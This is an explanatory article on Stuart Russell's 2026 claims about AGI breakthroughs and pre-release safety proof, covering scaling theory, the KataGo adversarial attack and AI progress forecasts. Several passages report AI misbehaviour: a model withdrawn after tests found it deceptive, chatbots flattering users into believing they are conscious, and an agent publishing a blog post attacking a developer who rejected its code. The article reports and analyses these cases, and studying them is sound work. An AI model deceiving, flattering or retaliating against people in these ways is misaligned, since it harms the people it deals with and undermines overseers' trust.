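# Stuart Russell's two claims of February 2026: AGI needs several more breakthroughs, and AI should be shown to be safe before release

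## What Russell said in February 2026

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2026, in interviews and talks around an international AI summit in New Delhi, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is still several breakthroughs away and that making today's systems larger will not be enough to reach it. He uses AGI to mean AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every relevant dimension. He also called on lawmakers to require companies to show that an AI system is safe before releasing it to customers or the public, as builders of nuclear plants and aircraft must do.

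Russell made both claims in an episode of the podcast *AI Futures* published on 5 February (Suri, 2026). The host, Anirudh Suri, is a venture capitalist and policy adviser. He produced the series with India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology as a prelude to the India AI Impact Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies held from 16 to 20 February.

The familiar wording of Russell's forecast, "We're Still Several Major Breakthroughs Away from AGI", is the headline of Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of the episode dated 13 February. The summary credits the phrase to him again in its closing commentary but never quotes it as part of a longer remark. His verbatim remarks express a similar view. "I've never really bought into this scaling argument," he said, according to *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, a newspaper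 report of the conversation. That report gets the title of his textbook wrong, but its quotations match Stellar Moments' almost exactly where both quote the same remark.

The comparison with nuclear plants and aircraft is also available only in paraphrase. Stellar Moments reported that Russell wants legislators to name forbidden behaviours, or "red lines", and to make developers prove before deployment that their systems will not cross them, and that he compared this to the treatment of nuclear power plants, airplanes and medicines. There is little reason to doubt the substance, because he has made the same comparison in his own words elsewhere. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* he said the field needs to be "much more like aviation, and nuclear power", and compared its present state to "avant-garde cookery theater". At a conference in Munich in January 2026, a journalist asked him when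 he had turned from optimist to sceptic. He replied that a person who keeps reactors from exploding is not a sceptic about nuclear energy (Bomke, 2026, *It's time to get rid of the CEO*).

He also used the example of nuclear power to answer the complaint that regulation holds back useful technology. He told Suri that the industry's failure at Chernobyl ended its growth, and the newspaper report quotes him as saying, "Without safety you don't get the benefits."

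Russell was blunter in Delhi. In an interview with the news agency AFP on 17 February, carried in the Indian broadcaster NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026), he accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies gamble with everyone's life. He believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm, but that none can do so alone because investors would fire them. At a separate NDTV event in the city, he asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". He also said there that one chief executive had told him privately that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case, since it would get governments to regulate, as reported in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Nobody outside those private talks can check such stories,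 and his accounts differ a little. He told AFP that "some" chief executives had said in public that they wished to stop, but told NDTV that only one had, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic.

A week later he spoke in Paris at a conference of UNESCO and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports that he asked the audience to imagine a world that was developing something like AGI and had set up tests, all of which its systems then failed. His point was that the behaviour of existing systems should already have prompted policymakers to act.

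### Who Russell is

Russell has a physics degree from Oxford and a doctorate in computer science from Stanford, and has taught at Berkeley for about 40 years. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig in the mid-1990s, and more than 1,500 universities now use it. Even the first edition ended with a section headed "What if we succeed?" He told Bomke that at the time he thought dangerous systems were very far off, and assumed researchers would find safeguards with real guarantees once the risks became apparent. A sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014 changed his mind. He still saw no roadmap to AGI, but he could see that one might emerge, and he began to work on how people would stay in control. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which advocates "provably beneficial" AI (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’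 in the AI arms race*). He is also president of IASEAI, which held its first conference in February 2025 (SRI, *The path to safe, ethical AI*). He has signed open letters calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems and for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists agree that it can be made safe. His forecast about AGI is therefore an expert's opinion on a question that divides experts, and he is a committed advocate of showing that AI is safe before release.

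### The terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Numbers representing a picture or a piece of text pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes the outcome on. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the output the developers want, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Its developers can read every parameter and still be unable to predict what it will do, and much of the argument about safety starts from that fact.

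A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Today's chatbots and agents are built on these models. Agents are systems that let a model act, for example by running code or using websites. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. This training usually rewards correct solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming.

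Scaling means improving AI with more data, computing power and parameters while keeping the same basic method. In Russell's forecast, a breakthrough is a new idea about how to build AI. The border between them is less sharp than either side tends to assume. Someone could count the reasoning model as a breakthrough, in which case fewer are still to come. Russell does not. According to Stellar Moments, he thinks the move from larger language models to longer reasoning replaced one scaling argument with another after returns had diminished, and he rejects both arguments. His underlying objection is that the field is training circuits when it needs programs.

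Russell sets a high standard for AGI. In his written statement to the US Senate (2023), he described the field's long-standing goal as general-purpose systems that match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension". A system that outdid every living mathematician but could not learn an unfamiliar job from a few days of watching would fall short, if that kind of learning is relevant. Other people set lower standards, and some disagreements about when AGI will arrive come from this difference.

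Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. Russell talks more often about the control problem, which he describes in his Senate statement as the question of how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. Alignment is the most hopeful answer, because an AI that pursues what people want would need little restraint.

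### Two meanings of "prove"

In the Munich interview, published as *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Handelsblatt asked Russell which rules he would impose on companies on the way to AGI. He answered that they must prove that it is safe and that it benefits people. How strict this requirement is depends on whether "prove" is taken in its mathematical or its legal sense.

In mathematics, a proof derives a conclusion from stated assumptions by steps that anyone can check. If the assumptions hold, so does the conclusion. Engineers can do this for some software. They write down a property, such as that a program never touches memory outside its own area, and then show from the code that no input can violate it. The proof covers only the property they wrote down and a mathematical description of the machine, so its value depends on how well both match the world. Nobody has managed to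 state "does not harm people" as a property that could be proved mathematically.

In law, proving something means that the party with the burden of proof supplies evidence that meets a set standard. For a product, that party must show that the probability of a stated harm is below a stated limit. Tests, operating records, engineering analysis and theorems can all count as evidence. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. Three thousand trials without a failure therefore give 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand uses, assuming that the trials resemble real use and that the system does not behave differently under test. A regulator might accept such evidence for a minor harm, although it is not a mathematical proof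 that the system never fails.

Russell has asked for both kinds. In his talk he described the stronger one, in which AI systems are "safe by construction" and developers who had done their job properly would not need to test at all. His request in Delhi for acceptable levels of risk is of the legal kind, since a limit above zero allows some chance of failure. The two are compatible if the law sets the limit and developers have to find the evidence that they meet it, which may or may not include a mathematical proof.

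Either way, someone has to define the harm first, which Russell concedes is hard. Handelsblatt quotes him as saying that "safe" is fairly simple to define for an aircraft but difficult to define for AI.

### Why the claims do not conflict

Russell's forecast that AGI needs several more breakthroughs seems at first to weaken his demand that AI be shown to be safe before release. If AGI depends on ideas nobody has had yet, strict rules seem premature, and a government might reasonably wait to impose them.

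Russell first replies that nobody can schedule a breakthrough. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) sketched the likely course of AI over the following decade, but said the breakthroughs that lead to general-purpose AI were much harder to predict. So when he says AGI is "several breakthroughs away", he is not estimating how many years it will take. The breakthroughs could take decades, or they could come quickly given how much money is now in the field. He puts investment at around $3 trillion for 2026 to 2028, although he complains that nearly all of it backs the same approach.

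When AGI arrives also matters less than whether people find a way to control it first. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. Russell told NDTV that the world still has no answer to Turing. If he is right, even a long wait for AGI may not leave enough time, because work on control has no timetable either. Russell has also become more pessimistic about that work. In January he told Bomke that researchers had "initial answers" and a theoretical framework for building AI that demonstrably benefits people. Later in the year OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning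 AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, whose headline gives his more general conclusion.

Some harms are already happening without AGI. Russell told Suri that he receives messages from people who have become convinced that a chatbot is conscious, in some cases because the chatbot told them to write to him. He blames the systems' tendency to flatter users. In Delhi he described an agent that had offered code to a software project and been turned down. According to NDTV's *We Are Losing Control*, the agent then published a blog post accusing the developer of bias and ego, which it later removed. These cases support rules for the systems that companies sell now, whatever one thinks about AGI. They are weak evidence for the larger claim Russell made when discussing the second case, that humanity seems to be losing control today. The blog post shows that an agent can harm a stranger, but not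 that people are unable to switch such a system off.

A person can therefore accept Russell's forecast and reject his demand, or the reverse. The first question is whether current methods can reach AGI with more data, computing power and refinement, or whether AGI needs ideas that nobody has yet had. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI saw systems that point to AGI "coming into view" and that Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, denied that scaling up language models would ever be enough, and most academics appeared to side with him. The second question is whether a developer must show that a system is safe before releasing it, and if so, to whom and with how much evidence. Governments disagree on this. Bove places China and the European Union among those that have taken a stricter approach, while India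 has chosen a largely deregulatory one and the Trump administration has sought to scrap most of the rules that American states have made.

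## Russell's case that scaling will not produce AGI

Russell told the writer Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that a neural network is a circuit, and that training adjusts the strengths of its connections. According to Stellar Moments, he thinks the field has done almost nothing else since 2012. He describes programs as a different kind of mathematical object, "massively more expressive and capable than circuits", and believes that scaling has only hidden the difference. He compared investors in scaling to people who see a working steam generator the size of a living room and decide to keep enlarging it until it is a gigawatt power station.

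The claim could be about what a circuit can represent or what training can find. Russell usually makes both points together, but the evidence for each is very different.

### Circuits and programs

Parity is the problem of determining whether a string of 1s and 0s contains an odd number of 1s. A short program can solve it by starting with the answer "even", reading the string one digit at a time, and flipping its answer whenever it reads a 1. The program works on strings of any length because it repeats the same rule for each digit.

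A circuit of the kind Russell means has no loops. Signals pass through a fixed number of layers, so the designer must provide parts for every digit in advance. Suppose the circuit has one layer of AND gates, each of which detects a particular pattern in some of the digits, and a single OR gate that turns on if any AND gate does. An AND gate that ignored even one digit would respond to two strings that differ only in that digit, and one of the two would have an even number of ones. Each AND gate must therefore check all *n* digits, so it detects exactly one string, and the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them to cover every string with an odd number of ones. That is 512 gates for 10 digits and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. Adding layers reduces the number of AND and OR gates needed, but for any fixed number of layers it still grows faster than any power of *n*.

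The units of a neural network can do more than this, because they add up their inputs and so can count. A network can compute the parity of *n* digits with *n* units, where unit *k* switches on if at least *k* of the digits are ones, and a final unit that adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. The total is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. About 100 units are therefore enough to compute parity perfectly for 100 digits. But the network has no connection for a 101st digit, and a person or a training process has to find the right thresholds. If training finds them from strings of up to 100 digits, the examples don't determine the answer for longer strings. Multiplication is similar. The method children learn at school works for numbers of any length, but a network that learns from examples of short products may have found that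 method or one that only agrees with it on short numbers.

Russell's favourite example is chess. His 2015 review article, *Unifying Logic and Probability*, compares how much space the rules take in different formal languages. They take one page in first-order logic, in which one can refer to objects and make statements about all of them at once. They take 100,000 pages in propositional logic, which has a separate symbol for each fact, and a complete table of positions and moves would take 10³⁸ pages. Russell's slides for a Paris talk with the same title show where the extra pages come from. Propositional logic needs one symbol for "white king on c4 at move 12" and another for every other combination of piece, square and move. First-order logic has a single relation, On, with blanks for the colour, piece, square and time. He put circuits in the same class as propositional logic.

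Russell cares about the length of a description because he thinks concise models are the ones a machine can learn. A standard result in learning theory partly supports him. Suppose a learner finds a rule that takes *k* bits to write down and fits all its training examples. If it had at least (*k* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*))/*ε* examples, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the rule will be wrong on less than a fraction *ε* of new cases of the same kind. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to *k*, so a description 100,000 times longer needs about 100,000 times as much data.

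Applying this argument to modern networks has two weaknesses. First, the formula gives an amount of data that is sufficient but may not be necessary. In practice, large networks learn from far less data than their number of parameters would suggest, seemingly because training favours simple functions. Second, modern networks need less repetition than propositional logic does. A language model applies the same parameters to every word in a passage, and an image network applies the same small filter at every point of a picture, which is a limited way of stating a rule once for all positions. The chess example shows why Russell expects circuits to learn badly, but finding out whether a trained network has done so requires examining what it has learned.

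### The Go experiment

Russell co-authored one of the best-known attempts to do that. In the board game Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A short program can work out which stones belong to a group. It marks one stone, then marks every neighbour of the same colour, and repeats until none are left. The method works for any shape on any board. A fixed circuit could also do it on a 19-by-19 board, but only if it could handle long, winding groups.

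In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go system. Russell gave them guidance and general feedback. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search program that looks ahead. It learned by playing against itself. The team trained a second network, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves and had no access to KataGo's parameters, but it could query KataGo's network about any position during training and play.

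The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early under the scoring rules that Go programs use. This was more a loophole than a misunderstanding of Go, so the team closed it with a hand-written rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The team trained a new adversary against the patched system. This one let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often changed only one move before the capture.

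The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. Its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman systems it had not been trained against.

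KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was more of the same training, which newer versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning from each other. The third was a Go system built on a vision transformer, a type of network in which every part of the board can exchange information with every other part in a single layer. KataGo's own network mostly passes information between neighbouring points.

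| Defender | Search per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of 2022, with the rule against early passing | none | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same | 4,096 steps | 95.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo of 2022, without that rule | 10 million steps | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo of May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 steps | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
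| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 steps | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 steps | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 steps | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The repairs helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, for example, a new attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 steps ahead of each move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Search also helped in the original experiment, though 10 million steps take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Still, every defender lost to some version of the ring attack, including versions that a person could counter as easily as the first. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

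KataGo's developer suggested that its network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that the method breaks down on large groups. One would expect this from Russell's argument, since the network learned an approximation that works on common shapes instead of the general rule. The developer blamed the type of network, but the vision transformer lost as well. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause. A system that plays only against copies of itself rarely reaches the positions that would expose its mistake, so training does little to correct it.

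If they are right, a circuit could represent the correct rule, but KataGo's training failed to produce it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system can be far better than any human on average without having a concept that beginners learn in one lesson. It is much weaker evidence that no amount of training could teach the concept, and the system it tested could not reason in words or write a program to count its stones.

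### What reasoning steps and code change

Language models can do both, which is important for the claim about expressive power. Nearly all are transformers, networks in which each layer lets every position in a text use information from other positions. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, studies models that write out intermediate steps. The two had already analysed a transformer's single pass as a circuit. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports that essentially all known results for a single pass place transformers inside a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, gates that can count, and a total number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. It includes parity and multiplication, but theorists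 have long conjectured that it excludes tracing connections through a network of arbitrary size, the general form of the Go problem.

Russell is therefore right about a single pass, and a larger model of the same design would still be in the class. But a model can go beyond the class if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. Asked about the parity of 1011, it can write the running answer after each digit, 1, 1, 0, 1, and each step requires only the previous answer and the next digit. The same circuit runs at every step, and the repetition happens outside it. The survey explains that a transformer with no limit on the number of steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The text it writes serves as the machine's memory, and the model carries out the machine's computation step by step.

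Writing a few steps before the answer adds little to what a transformer can compute, while writing thousands adds a lot. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about 20 steps for a million digits) and the network calculates with a fixed number of decimal places, one common model of a transformer can still compute only what the AND and OR circuits that cannot handle parity can compute. If the steps grow in proportion to the length, another idealised transformer can compute everything that a conventional machine computes in linear time, but nothing that requires more than quadratic time.

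A model with access to a programming tool can compute parity more easily by writing a three-line loop and having an ordinary computer run it, which gives exact answers for inputs of any length. Taken literally, "circuits, not programs" is therefore wrong about today's reasoning models and agents. The network inside is a circuit, but the whole system can express any program, within the memory and time limits of any real computer.

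The theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, so Russell can still make a narrower argument about learning. One difficulty is that learned steps are usually a little unreliable. If a model gets one step in a thousand wrong, at random, and never checks its work, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake and about a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000. Running code removes this problem for calculations, and checking reduces it wherever mistakes are easy to recognise.

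Code helps less where nobody knows what program to write. A model can write a loop that computes parity because its training data contain the rule many times. It has no comparable recipe for judging whether a research plan is promising, so it relies on what its network has learned from examples. Russell can fairly say that the model still uses its circuit to make this judgement, with gaps that may be as hard to see as KataGo's. In his Munich interview he was more generous to reasoning models than on the podcast, saying that they combine language models with classical methods for exploring many lines of thought, which brings them closer to AGI, though probably not close enough without new ideas.

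### How much data a learner needs

Russell's other main argument is that current systems need far too many examples to learn. On the podcast, according to Stellar Moments, he said an AI system might need four or five billion examples to learn things a person learns from four or five. He had given smaller numbers in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics institute in New York. He said that a child learns what a giraffe is from a picture book, which doesn't contain 2 million giraffes, but that machines needed thousands or millions of examples to learn a visual concept. He didn't tie the numbers to a measurement in either interview, so they are best read as illustrations.

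He also explained there why it matters. A taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years drives for about 100 million seconds, and a good one has no serious accident in that time. A system working the same hours that made one serious mistake per million seconds would have an accident about once a month. Most of the difference comes from unusual situations, which are rare in the training data. People cope with them because they know what they are trying to achieve and how the car and the road behave, so they can work out what to do. Russell thought that driverless cars would need to look ahead in the same way, as chess programs do, and he praised Waymo for building its cars like that.

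Defenders of scaling have a good reply to the giraffe example. The child has already watched the world for a couple of years, with a visual system that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. The fair comparison is with a network that has finished its general training and then sees one new animal. Large models do well on that test. If a user explains an invented word or the rules of a made-up game in a few sentences, the model can usually apply them without any change to its parameters. The part of the learning that needs the most data and computing happens once, in a data centre, and every copy of the model starts with what was learned.

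Russell would accept part of this, since he wrote in his 2022 essay that prior knowledge is essential if a system is to generalise from a few examples. He objects to how the models acquire theirs, which involves processing thousands of times more text than any person has ever read. Models may be unable to acquire knowledge this way in fields with little data. The Go experiment is also a problem for the reply. KataGo had already mastered everything else about Go when it was trained on ring positions for over a year, and it still lost to slight variations. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain the defence to a novice.

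In the same essay, Russell required general-purpose AI to learn *quickly* to perform well in any setting where people can. A model that needed a billion examples to learn chemistry would not meet that requirement, even though it knows chemistry. A defender of scaling might answer that only the finished system's ability matters, which is correct for many commercial purposes.

### The abilities he says are missing

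Russell has been fairly consistent about which breakthroughs he is waiting for. He gave four in getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview about his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

- real, rather than superficial, understanding of human language;
- control over one's own thinking, so that a system spends its effort on what is useful for the task;
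- cumulative learning, in which a system builds new concepts and theories on those it already has;
- reasoning and planning over long periods.

He considered the last of these the most important. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of small decisions about muscle movements. People manage this by planning at many levels at once, from a slight turn of the steering wheel to a week's project to a career, and moving easily between them. Machines mostly could not create such levels for themselves.

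His 2022 essay repeated three of the four and left out control over one's own thinking. It called the language systems of the time "brittle and often parrot-like", which describes the models of 2026 poorly. Russell had half expected this improvement, since he told the Carnegie Council that the 2020s would probably be the decade when the field figured out language. But the progress came largely from scaling, the method he doubted. Reasoning models have also gained some control over their own thinking, because training teaches them when to try another approach. If scaling and training produce more of the abilities on his list, those abilities will not have required breakthroughs, even though they were missing when he listed them.

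Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's centre in Berkeley, raised this possibility when he reviewed *Human Compatible* for the *Alignment Newsletter*. He could imagine learning alone producing powerful AI, without the conceptual advances on the list, and thought that OpenAI and DeepMind were implicitly betting on it. He also pointed out that the book leaves open whether further breakthroughs would be needed after these, so the list can't be used to work out how many remain.

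Current methods have made the least progress on cumulative learning. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. An agent can reread its notes and save the programs it writes, but its discoveries do not change the underlying network. Whether good notes are an adequate substitute for such changes is an open question. People also rely on notes, but they understand the subject better after writing them.

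Russell's alternative is systems made of separate, understandable parts, based on logic and probability, with neural networks to interpret raw images and sound. In 2022 he expected the field to swing back towards such systems within a decade, though he acknowledged that this view was far from universal. The basic tool is the probabilistic program, which describes how events cause one another and how likely they are. In one line of such a program, a programmer can specify that a burglar alarm depends on a burglary at the same house and an earthquake in the same region, for any number of houses. A conventional probability network needs separate parts for each house. Russell says the model behind a new monitoring system for the nuclear test ban treaty took only a few minutes to write in this style, although in operation it may track hundreds of thousands of uncertain quantities.

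He maintains that machines could learn such programs from data, much as scientists arrive at theories. So far no system built mainly this way has come close to a large language model's range of abilities, which is the biggest gap in his case for the alternative. He could still be right about the limits of scaling even if the alternative fails.

Russell accepts that the replacement could come soon. He likes to recall that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. When the Munich interviewer pressed him in January 2026, he said his gut feeling was a 25% chance that the necessary breakthroughs would come before the investment bubble burst.

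### Who shares his doubt

In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell said that his co-author Peter Norvig thinks the field already has the basic template of AGI, as the Wright brothers had the basic template of an aeroplane. Russell sided with Yann LeCun, who regards large language models as a possible detour on the way to AGI. LeCun's main reason is different from Russell's. He argues that text records only a small part of what a young child or an animal knows about the physical world, and that a machine needs to learn a model of that world, largely from video and other sensory data, so that it can predict the effects of its actions.

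Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has another reason. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulation, so an agent must constantly correct its picture of the world from experience. A network that stops learning when its developers release it cannot do this. One obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills when they train on new material. Sutton considers this problem "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.

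Sutton agrees with Russell that something is missing, which is surprising because he wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay that supporters of scaling often quote. It argues that general methods backed by more computing power keep beating systems that rely on knowledge built in by researchers. Russell, by contrast, wants AI systems to contain more explicit knowledge. Each would probably reject the other's remedy, so their agreement is better evidence for the forecast that new ideas are needed than for the argument about circuits and programs.

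Many other researchers shared Russell's doubt, at least until recently. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents worked at universities, where few people can train the largest models. Reasoning models had been on the market for only about six months, and it is unclear whether "current approaches" includes a language model that reasons at length and runs its own code.

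## The case that current methods will reach AGI soon

Russell reported in *AI: What If We Succeed?* that Peter Norvig thinks the field already has the basic template for AGI, much as the Wright brothers had the template for the aeroplane. The Wrights' first flight, in 1903, covered 37 metres. Later engineers changed nearly every part of the machine, but they kept fixed wings for lift, an engine for thrust and a way to control the aircraft about three axes. If Norvig is right, a language model that can reason and act is like the 1903 aircraft, and the remaining work is engineering. The analogy doesn't quite settle whether AGI needs more breakthroughs, because the jet engine was also a new idea, and one could call it either a breakthrough or an improvement to the template.

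People who expect AGI soon usually give two reasons. AI's measured abilities have been rising quickly for years and will pass the human level if they keep rising. AI also does a growing share of AI research, so it may find any ideas that are still missing.

### Extending the trends

People who expect current methods to reach AGI soon most often cite the growing length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that this horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. By July 2026 the best models often finished tasks that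 would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of tasks hard enough to measure them properly.

A simple model explains how the horizon can grow so fast. If a task has *n* steps and the AI fails at each with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is one half when *n* is about 0.69/*p*. An AI that fails once in 1,000 steps has a horizon of about 690 steps. One that fails once in 2,000 has a horizon twice as long, though a user would hardly notice the difference on a short task.

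Wiblin explains the sudden usefulness of coding agents in much the same way. In October 2025 many people in the industry thought agents would need continual learning, or another major design change, before they could do significant jobs. Two months later, programmers were showing off whole applications that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had written over 10 or 20 hours from a single short prompt. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles in between. Developers had just used more data, computing power and training by reward. This is a problem for Russell's view that cumulative learning is one of the missing breakthroughs, because it suggests that an AI can do a good deal of valuable work without it, though not that it can do everything.

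Starting from 24 hours in mid-2026, a time horizon that doubled every four months would reach about nine months of full-time work by mid-2028, while one that doubled every seven months would reach only six and a half weeks. It is also unclear what task length would amount to AGI, or even to a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development that year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used time horizons to predict an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that this required a three-year horizon at 80% reliability. He cut the requirement to one year because a new model had impressed him, which helped move his median date from late 2029 to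 mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Wiblin has other reservations. METR's tasks are clearly specified problems in software, security and machine learning, where a computer can check the result, and AI companies have worked harder on coding than on any other skill. The people METR timed were new to the code, and someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. Completing half the tasks is also a low standard for replacing anyone. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its time horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

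Broader measures also show rapid progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from about 40 tests in different fields. Wiblin says it rose steadily from 2022 to 2024, and has risen two to three times faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, although other ways of analysing the data show a smaller change. But a fast trend can't continue indefinitely, so anyone who extends one to AGI needs a reason to think it will last that long. For example, Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it had in early 2026, it would equal the world's economic output in early 2028.

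People who trusted the trends have at least predicted the past two years better than those who didn't. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised that figure to 75%.

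### AI that speeds up AI research

To improve an AI model, a researcher thinks of a change, writes the code, trains a small model with it, measures the result and decides whether to try it on a large one. Anthropic says its model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code. If better models do more of these steps, and do them faster, the next models will arrive sooner and do even more of the work. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

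The most direct answer to Russell is that today's methods only have to produce a system good enough at research to find better methods, even if they are not sufficient for AGI themselves. Kokotajlo made this argument to Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He expects limitations such as the huge amount of data that models need to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research.

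The best public evidence that the loop has begun comes from Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

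METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which included models the company had not released. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

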